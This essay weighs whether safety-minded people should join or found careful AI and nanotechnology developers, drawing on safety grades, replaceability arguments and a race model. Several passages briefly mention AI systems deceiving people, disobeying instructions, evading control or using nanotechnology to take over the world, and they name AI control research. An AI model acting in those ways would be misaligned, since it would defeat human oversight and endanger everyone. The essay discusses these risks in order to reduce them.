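The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in the early 2000s, addressed the same problem. It took a position between "resignation", or letting the technology arrive however it may, and the "relinquishment" that Joy had called for. CRN maintained that the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development.

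In a story in Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, campaigners persuade the democracies to outlaw nanotechnology after researchers have published the basic methods. Respectable researchers drop out, governments start secret programmes because they cannot be sure others have not done the same, and small extremist groups see an opportunity. The chapter favours keeping development in the open, "in relatively responsible hands".

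CRN's claim leaves out the possibility that nobody develops the technology, as has happened so far with molecular manufacturing. In 2003 Phoenix had very little doubt that it would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years (Kurzweil Library, *Molecular Manufacturing*, 2003). The claim is more convincing when several well-funded groups are close to success, as they are in AI.

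CRN wanted a new international body to lead. KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) reported that CRN feared people would use the technology to make dangerous weapons secretly or in huge numbers, and wanted an administration of "global scope" to deal with this. Designing such a body would be extremely difficult, and getting countries to accept it would be harder still. According to the press release, Foresight Institute's *CRN issues call for global administration of MNT*, Treder thought the job might take twenty years, perhaps longer than developing the technology, so he wanted work to begin at once. Five years later, in an article listed by Nanotechnology Now, he was still asking whether world politics had made the idea any more likely.

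A single administration would have no rival to race against, so it could be as slow and careful as it liked. For the same reason, nobody outside it could correct its mistakes or resist it if the wrong people took control. Drexler's worry about the power of the leading force would fully apply to it.

Both schemes also assume that there will be a leader to choose. In a 2014 interview with Open Philanthropy, Phoenix said the technology might develop either through a government programme, possibly secret, like the Manhattan Project, or through a loose public community of hobbyists. A community of hobbyists would have no central organisation for a careful person to join. AI is more like the government programme, because training the most capable models costs so much that few organisations can attempt it.

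### Six criteria

Drexler's requirements for the leading force can serve as a checklist for a company, a state programme or an international body.

| Criterion | Question to ask | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can it find the dangers in its own systems and keep thieves out? | Test results that outsiders have repeated |
| Readiness to stop | What result would make it halt, even if rivals carried on? | A delay that cost it money |
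| Size of lead | Could it lose six months and still be first? | Comparisons with its rivals' best systems |
| Power to overrule the leaders | Who can block a release that the chief executive wants? | Written powers, and a case where someone used them |
| Openness to inspection | Can outsiders examine the work before release and publish what they find? | Access for inspectors whom the developer does not pay |
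| Use of power afterwards | What would it do with a decisive advantage, and who could prevent it? | Binding limits, and its past conduct when it had the upper hand |

The criteria depend on one another. A developer with a long lead has time to stop, but no rival can restrain it, so its intentions matter more. Competence is a virtue only in a developer willing to stop, since a skilled but reckless team will reach the dangerous stage sooner. A company's promise to halt is not very credible if keeping it would bankrupt the company.

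### What the published grades show

The fullest public comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth and latest edition came out in July. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in the domains they knew about, using a fixed standard and weighting the indicators as they thought right. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

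| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
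| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Safety frameworks" are the companies' published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. "Existential safety" covers their preparation for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed humans. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is wide and appears in every domain. Smaller gaps mean much less. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so a slight change in one reviewer's grades could have reversed their order. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, current harms and information sharing. Both received a D+ in existential safety, the domain closest to what a safety-minded person worries about.

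Meta and Z.ai rank differently depending on the criterion. On risk assessment, which covers how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, Meta received a D+ (1.3 points on the institute's scale) and Z.ai an F (0). On current harms, which covers benchmark results, real incidents and military use, Z.ai received a C- (1.7) and Meta a D- (0.7). Based on these two domains alone, Meta would rank above Z.ai only if risk assessment received more than about 43% of the weight.

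The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades for judging how ready a developer is to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

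The comments also address who can overrule a company's leaders. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Almost no company has its safety tests reviewed by people with no ties to it, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the company had used the model widely internally.

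Companies control most of the evidence, and the Future of Life Institute cannot check their claims, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as much as bad practice. The institute could not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, the danger Drexler took most seriously, because companies rarely disclose this. The grades also do not cover the size of a company's lead. Some indicators reward cooperation with the institute itself, such as answering its survey. The institute publishes the grades partly to put pressure on companies' reputations, which gives companies a reason to improve their paperwork first. The grades cannot be converted into probabilities of catastrophe, so the risk from a company with a C+ might be only slightly lower than from one with an F, or many times lower.

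Other comparisons test the products. In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that an independent tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Such tests depend less on what a company chooses to disclose, but a well-behaved model does not show that its maker would stop when it should.

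### The best of a bad set may still be unacceptable

A developer can rank first and still handle safety badly. The reviewers found that even the three strongest companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for the most extreme risks. One reviewer, the AI researcher David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous". According to this objection, a safety-minded person who joins the company with the C+ makes the mistake of judging it by comparison with the companies that got F's.

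Defenders of taking part can reply that a bad option may still be much better than the alternative. In the invented figures used earlier, the careful project carried a 12% risk of catastrophe and the careless one 20%. Both risks are appalling, but if one of the two projects is certain to lead, replacing the careless one with the careful one saves a great many lives on average. The reply depends on that certainty, because if refusal and opposition could delay both projects, there is a third option.

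Whether any developer is acceptable is a separate question from which one is best, and it helps to answer it before ranking them. Someone might decide, for example, to work only for a company where a body independent of the chief executive can block a release and where outsiders can publish what they find. A person who waits until after the ranking to set a minimum is likely to fit it to whichever company came top, and so may forget, as the philosopher Hannah Arendt warned, that the lesser evil is still an evil. But if every careful person applies a strict minimum and every company fails it, the leading projects lose the employees most likely to object from within.

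### Every developer thinks it is the careful one

OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they believed they could be more careful. Bengio complains that every American company makes a similar claim about itself. These claims cannot all be true, even though the people making them are equally confident.

A developer's belief that it is the safest is weak evidence that it is careful. Suppose a third of developers are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones believe they are the safest. Learning that a developer believes this raises the chance that it is careful from 33% to about 35%. An employee's confidence in their employer is also weak evidence, since people tend to join companies they already admire and then work with colleagues who agree.

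The remedy is to look for conduct that careless developers are unlikely to copy. If 30% of careful developers would give up a large contract to keep a safety limit, but only 5% of careless ones would, seeing a developer do so raises the chance that it is careful from 33% to 75%. These figures are also invented, but they show why such sacrifices deserve far more weight than mission statements.

Real conduct is harder to judge because a company can be firm on one issue and give way on another. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over limits on the use of its models, but also weakened its pledge to pause. The first act will reassure someone who fears military misuse, but a reader who fears losing control of AI will probably give more weight to the second.

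### The state may take the decision away

Drexler assumed that a government would control the leading force. Anyone choosing a careful company therefore also has to consider the government with authority over it, and the events of 2026 gave American companies good reason to do the same.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. Anthropic refused and lost the contract, as the Future of Life Institute records. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. In October, the company asked for a rehearing, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

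The court's reasoning complicates the argument for taking part. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A careful developer is worth having because it can control how its technology behaves, but the court treated that control as grounds for distrust. The government also had other suppliers, such as xAI, which has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints".

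A company that keeps its limits on how its system is used may still not know what a government does within them. When interviewers pressed Amodei about his company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that this use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

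The state can also step in before a product reaches the public or soon after. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request.

These interventions are also the best reply to the objection, because they show that a state can impose caution as well as remove it. The June order held back a powerful model over fears about its hacking abilities, the kind of check that many safety-minded people want. Courts can also restrain the state. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic's refusal also brought the dispute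 over autonomous weapons and surveillance into open court, which a more compliant supplier would not have done. But by mid-November the appeals court's ruling still stood, and the company had won no promise about how the military would use AI.

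## How much difference one person makes

If a company's first choice for a job says no, the company will usually offer it to someone else. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person declined it. When a replacement would take the job, the person who accepts it adds to the danger only the difference between the danger they create and the danger the replacement would have created. Any good they do there is also measured against what the replacement would have done.

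Many people inside AI companies worry about who would replace them if they left. Benton writes that safety researchers he knows feel caught between two bad choices. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm.

### Glover's chemical weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His example is a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better to drop such research, but correctly points out that someone else will otherwise take the job. Glover notes that a contract killer could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from a killer, but anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences will find it hard to answer.

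Glover starts with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes this is an illusion of scale, since saving one life is worth as much when a million other people are in danger as when nobody else is. In other cases the harm really is tiny, but Glover argues that it still counts, using the example of a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each of them takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have lost their whole lunch again. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each does one hundredth of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

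People use the weaker excuse about AI too. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. The adviser thought that what the newcomer learned would probably help safety by much more. If the work of all 6,000 added a hypothetical six percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone, each researcher's equal share would be ten in a million. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 80,000 deaths on average.

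The principle of divisibility does not rebut the weapons scientist's argument, because the total harm stays the same if a replacement takes the job. Glover does not think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?" either. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a proper version of the question has to describe the whole situation. The scientist would have to ask what would happen if everyone accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and again nothing would change.

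Glover's answer is to look at side effects. The scientist could look for useful research instead, which the rival candidate might never think of doing. Taking the job makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, while refusing on principle makes it a little less respectable and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals and warns that nobody can predict when one will start.

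Side effects do not always favour refusal. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and few other prospects might be right to take the job. But he is wary of someone who takes it to hold the research back by working slowly, because a person who pretends all day at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

### MacAskill's petrochemical engineer

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, used replaceability to defend some controversial careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work as a doctor for a charity and save ten lives a week. Many people want such jobs, so if she didn't take it, someone else would. If that person would have saved nine lives a week, Sophie makes a difference of one. If she instead takes a job that pays $150,000 a year and gives away two-thirds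 of her salary, nearly all the good her donations do is due to her, because hardly anyone else in that job would have done the same.

MacAskill then supposes that Sophie's best-paid option is at a petrochemical company whose emissions harm people worldwide. If she refused the job, someone else would take it. She would cause no more emissions than that person, and perhaps fewer, because she cares about the harm. Taking the job would therefore make nobody worse off, and her donations would help others. MacAskill concludes that the company's emissions give her no reason to refuse.

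The case is harder if her choices change who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades from the ones her replacement would have made, so some poor people suffer who otherwise would not have. MacAskill thinks the job can still be the better choice if she does not intend the harm and either does less of it than her replacement would or does far more good with her money. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. This is the kind of pretence that worried Glover.

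A reply on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog cites someone who had worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. He reckoned that everyone who turned mortgages into securities would have to give away "more than they have ever made" to undo the harm they had caused. The whole industry did that harm, so MacAskill can answer that no single trader caused it, but every trader could give the same answer. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle that the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does.

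MacAskill's argument applies only partly to AI. Sophie does good by donating what she earns, so at work she only has to be no worse than her replacement, but someone who joins an AI company to make it safer has to be better at the job than their replacement. MacAskill also assumes that plenty of equally good engineers want Sophie's job, and AI companies can't always count on having such applicants.

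### An invented example

Some invented figures show how replaceability can determine whether joining does good or harm. They are in millionths, so 1 means a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. The letters have different meanings here than in the earlier comparison of joining with refusing.

Net benefit = s − (1 − r)a − o

A careful person who takes the post removes an amount of risk, s, beyond what a replacement would have removed. The ordinary work of the post adds an amount of risk, a. If the person declined, someone equally able would fill the post with probability r, so joining adds only (1 − r)a. The last term, o, is the good the person would have done in a job outside the project.

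| Case | s | a | r | o | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | +1 |
| Break-even point | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder to replace | 2 | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | −1 |
| Easy to replace, with a useful job outside | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

If there is a 0.9 chance that someone else would have done the same dangerous work, a person who joins the project removes 2 units of risk and adds 1. If that chance falls to 0.7, the person adds 3 units and does net harm. Hardly anyone could estimate their own replaceability closely enough to tell these cases apart. In the first case, joining lowers the risk compared with doing nothing, but a useful job outside the project would lower it more if one were available.

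### How replaceable people are

In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job was typically close to zero, since someone else would have done the work. It sometimes used this idea, called replaceability, as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologised for doing so in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), and pointed out that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty. A person whose true effect is half their apparent effect still does a lot of harm in a very harmful job. 80,000 Hours suggested asking employers what they would do if they could not hire the person in question.

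It also pointed out that whoever gets the offer is usually the best candidate, and so will probably do the job better than the next one. In a harmful job, this means doing more harm. Suppose the easily replaced person in the example does the dangerous work 20% better than a replacement would, and so adds 12 units of harm instead of 10. A replacement would have added 9 on average, because there was a one in ten chance that the post would stay empty. Taking the job therefore increases the harm by 3, and the net benefit falls from +1 to −1.

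The value of s depends just as much on who the replacement is. People who apply to safety teams tend to care about safety. If half the possible replacements would have been just as careful, the first person in the table removes only 1.1 instead of 2, and the net benefit shrinks to 0.1. Benton's colleagues fear that less conscientious people would replace them. This fear is a stronger reason to stay in a post that careful people rarely apply for than in one that dozens of them want.

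Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that each replacement leaves a gap for another person to fill, and so on down a chain. If a safety-minded person takes an AI company job that would otherwise have gone to a researcher at an outside evaluator, the evaluator keeps that researcher, which makes up for some of the good the person could have done outside the company. If the job would have gone to a researcher at a rival AI company, the rival keeps the researcher instead.

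When someone declines a job, other hires usually make up for some of the lost work, but not all of it. A team with a fixed number of places and many applicants will still fill nearly all of them, while a company that hires every good engineer it can find will grow more slowly. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies as a sign that they are short of talent, so another recruit increases the amount of work that gets done. This suggests that engineers who make models more capable are often less replaceable than they think.

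A few researchers have skills that almost nobody else has. This gives them bargaining power, but it also means the company could not easily do the same dangerous work without them. If r, the share of the added risk that would exist without them, is 0.2 and the post adds 10 units of risk, the researcher adds 8 and has to remove more than 8 to do any good. It is therefore inconsistent for researchers to believe both that the company needs them too much to ignore their warnings and that it would do the same work without them.

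For some people, most of the benefit of joining lies in a small chance of doing something very important. In the example, s would be 2 if a person had one chance in 10,000 of stopping a release that carried a 2% risk of catastrophe. At one chance in 1,000, s would be 20 and the case for joining would be overwhelming, but at one in 100,000, s would be 0.2 and joining would do net harm. No one can measure such chances, and ambitious people may easily overestimate their own. Most of the harm may also lie in a small chance, since a researcher hired to improve a model might have the idea that makes it far more powerful.

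These figures will change as AI takes over more of the work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Once a company's models can do most of its research, the company will lose little when any one researcher leaves. A researcher who stays will then add less to the danger and have less power to reduce it.

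### Advice by role and by company

80,000 Hours' guide to working at frontier AI companies favours jobs aimed directly at preventing a catastrophe and advises against most others. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely, though it allows exceptions.

The guide also suggests that, of the different kinds of technical work, training larger models on more data speeds up AI development most. Adapting a finished model or building products with it probably speeds it up less, although good products attract money that pays for the next model. On this view, an engineer who builds a tool for hospitals adds less danger than one who plans the next big training run, even if both work for the same company.

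An earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, declined to say in 2023 which companies people should join. Events over the following year made 80,000 Hours more worried about such jobs, so it revised its advice. In late 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who regained control after employees threatened to quit. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff resigned, reportedly because the company had not given them computing power it had promised.

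The 2024 guide prefers companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks and employ teams to work on them. It ranks OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on that test, but warns that commercial pressure will make them all more alike. It advises applicants to judge a company by actions that require a sacrifice and to be wary of what its staff say.

Applicants should also watch for a change of role. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other posts to people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. Someone who was right to apply for the safety job could then end up in a post the guide advises against.

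The guide recommends jobs in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and in think tanks, universities and independent research groups. Government bodies pay less than AI companies, so they have more trouble recruiting. Someone who joins one may therefore be harder to replace than on a popular safety team, which would make a job outside the companies more valuable than it first appears. Bengio makes a similar appeal to company staff, telling them that LawZero and others like it lack "time, and people like you".

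### One more safety researcher

A researcher who was about to join a safety team weighed up the choice in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*. Companies have the newest models and the large amounts of computing power that many experiments need. Research done inside also reaches the systems that matter more easily, because a safety team's managers have the job of persuading the company to use it, while an outsider has to hope that someone there will read a paper and act on it. The post also lists experience and high pay as attractions.

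Far more people want to join AI companies' safety teams than the teams can hire, and the next best candidate may or may not be much worse. New recruits mostly speed up research that someone else has already planned. Most of the promising approaches to safety began outside the companies, which adopted them later. For example, the non-profit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. A researcher with an original idea may therefore make more difference outside the companies, while one who is good at running large experiments may do better inside, although many other applicants will have the same skill.

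The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide what character and values its model Claude should have. He thinks the kind of AI that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species". He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he based his decision on whether his own work there would do good. He believes some people he knows do good work at worse institutions.

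By that test, a person could be right to take a job at a harmful company or to refuse one at a good company. Carlsmith thought his background suited him unusually well to the job at Anthropic. He took seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from models that don't follow their instructions, which better instructions would not fix. He also accepted that, with so many safety-minded people already at Anthropic, another might do more good elsewhere. Much of his doubt about the move concerned what he could have done instead (o in the worked example), which many discussions of replaceability leave out.

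*Several promising software engineers have asked me* rejects this way of deciding. It always answers "No" when engineers ask whether to work at a frontier AI company, on the grounds that these companies mainly produce research that hastens the arrival of superhuman machines, and none is on course to make them safe. 80,000 Hours would usually give the same advice to an engineer who would make models more capable. For a security specialist, the argument must also show that helping the company would do more harm than the specialist would prevent by stopping thefts, which does not follow from the harm done by the company as a whole.

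### Whether to help Drexler

Peter McCluskey faced a similar choice about nanotechnology and reasoned through it publicly. Two months earlier, he had attended Drexler's launch of MSEP.one, free software for designing machines that build things atom by atom. Drexler hoped volunteers would use it to create a shared library of parts, and eventually a nanofactory design complete enough that critics would have to argue about how well it would work. McCluskey had the skills, and possibly the time, to make a modest difference to the project.

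He could not easily have used the excuse that someone else would do the work, because he expected few people to use the software without pay, and perhaps nobody would have replaced him. Most of what he contributed would not otherwise have been done, whether it turned out to be good or bad. His decision therefore depended on whether the project itself would make the world safer.

Twenty or more years earlier, McCluskey had been fairly eager to help develop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. He had since grown reluctant, and at least half of his reluctance was about AI. He saw a small chance that nanotechnology would let AI systems take control of the world when they otherwise couldn't. He thought it more likely to affect whether a country or company with a lead in AI could conquer everyone else. Both dangers made it seem safer to delay nanotechnology until the most chaotic period of AI development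 was over.

Drexler answered that AI might soon develop nanotechnology anyway, and that governments would plan better if they knew how powerful it could be. McCluskey doubted that governments would react. Sceptics had not read the existing detailed designs, and he wondered how much it would help leaders to learn that the machines were physically possible. He thought investors might listen and pass the warning on, but only if someone showed them a way to make money from nanotechnology within ten years. Doing so would probably make the technology arrive sooner, perhaps before the world was ready for it. He leaned tentatively towards not helping, and asked his readers for advice.

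## Whether a careful competitor makes the race safer

People who found a careful AI company add a competitor to the race, so their decision matters far more than one recruit's. The new company might build the technology first and more safely, or lead its rivals to adopt safer practices. It might also strengthen race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to be less careful to avoid falling behind.

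### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams that all want to avoid a disaster but also want to win. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

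A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility to the other teams. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but a team can overtake a more skilled rival by dropping a few precautions when µ is small.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all of them have settled on the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains d × se/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it d/n. The gain equals the cost when

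s = µ/(en)

and teams choose complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each settles on s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team lowers s to one third and raises the risk to 67%, although everyone dislikes disaster as much as before.

The result depends on what teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut the most precautions: a team with capability x chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. With µ = 1, the equations give these chances of disaster.

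| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to hurry if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind.

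Extra competitors can lower the risk in one situation, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. In other situations, Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams and building trust between them. Both would also make it easier to agree on more safety than the equilibrium provides.

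### Adding a team that never cuts corners

The teams in the model differ in skill but care equally about avoiding disaster, so none of them is a "careful competitor". The rules do allow for one, if a team commits to complete safety whatever the others do. With full hostility, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two ordinary teams produce a 50% risk. If a third team joins and keeps to complete safety, the other two settle on a safety level of s = 0.48. The careful team wins less than 4% of the time, and the risk stays at almost exactly 50%. If the third team instead cuts precautions as its rivals do, the risk rises to 67%.

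Reforming one of the two existing teams does much more good. If one team commits to complete safety and its rival chooses safety level s, the rival wins with probability 1 − s²/2. The rival's average payoff, s(1 − s²/2), is highest when s is about 0.82. It no longer has to cut safety so much to win, so the risk falls from 50% to 12%. On these assumptions, safety-minded people would do better to change a leading project than to start another. A new project does little harm only while its members accept that they will probably lose.

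Real races differ from the model in ways that could support either side of the argument. In the model, one team's safety research cannot help another, and each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, readers proposed adding a government regulator and pointed out that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work well. The model also doesn't allow a team to be wrong about the danger. A team without rivals would choose complete safety in the model, but a real developer might be careless even without competition.

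### When entry lowers the risk

Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe. A careful competitor, whose own risk would be 10%, enters and wins half the time, but rivalry makes both companies less careful and adds x percentage points to the risk of whichever wins. The total risk is then the average of 30 + x and 10 + x, or 20 + x, so entry reduces the risk only if x is below 10.

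The limit on x depends on how often the newcomer wins, on whether it stays careful, and on whether its rival learns from it.

| Case | Newcomer's chance of winning | Newcomer's own risk | Fall in the rival's risk from copying | Entry helps if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 50% | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Newcomer usually loses | 25% | 10% | 0 | 5 |
| Newcomer's standards slip | 50% | 20% | 0 | 5 |
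| Rival copies some precautions | 50% | 10% | 6 | 13 |

No one can measure how much a new competitor makes other AI developers hurry. OpenAI and Google were already competing when Anthropic entered, so only the extra hurry it caused counts against it. That could be much smaller than the effect of giving a lone developer its first rival. It could also be large if the newcomer becomes a leader, because rivals respond most to the company they are trying to catch.

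### Anthropic's case for competing

Anthropic's founders expected to reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as their own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, good practices attract talented people whom rivals also want, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

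Amodei says the strategy works best for the leading company but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company further back can still lead others to improve, though less powerfully. The blogger Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and drawing its rivals into both. The safety gains don't justify the added speed if even the best safety practice is still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it is. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for the company, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits.

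Anthropic also says that safety research needs advanced models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

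This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but a weaker reason to build them, since researchers might learn much the same things from another company's models. Outsiders have often lacked such access. But if outside evaluators can work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as Amodei now proposes, a safety-minded person has less need for their own frontier company.

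### Which safety policies rivals copied

Published safety policies are one test of whether a leader can set norms that others follow. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards required at each. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta its own framework in February 2025. All four share a basic design in which the company tests for dangerous abilities and adds protection when a model passes a threshold.

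The order of events fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. METR had helped develop the idea. The British government asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Some rivals would probably have written one without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and with less substance.

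Companies copied the documents more readily than they kept the demanding promises in them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic itself later dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. A norm that every company can abandon as soon as a competitor does gives little protection in a race. It still has some value, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its written commitments, and lawmakers can make the practice mandatory.

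### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay release, regardless of what rivals were doing, whenever it could build stronger models but could not meet the safety standards for them. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The company argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make it less safe overall.

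The founders had used the same argument to justify starting the company, and it can justify almost any later decision to keep going, because the company can always point to its rivals' carelessness as a reason not to stop. The argument may be correct each time, since a pause by one company could give the lead to a worse one. But the original pledge to pause mattered most when rivals were pressing ahead, because it would be unnecessary if they had all paused too.

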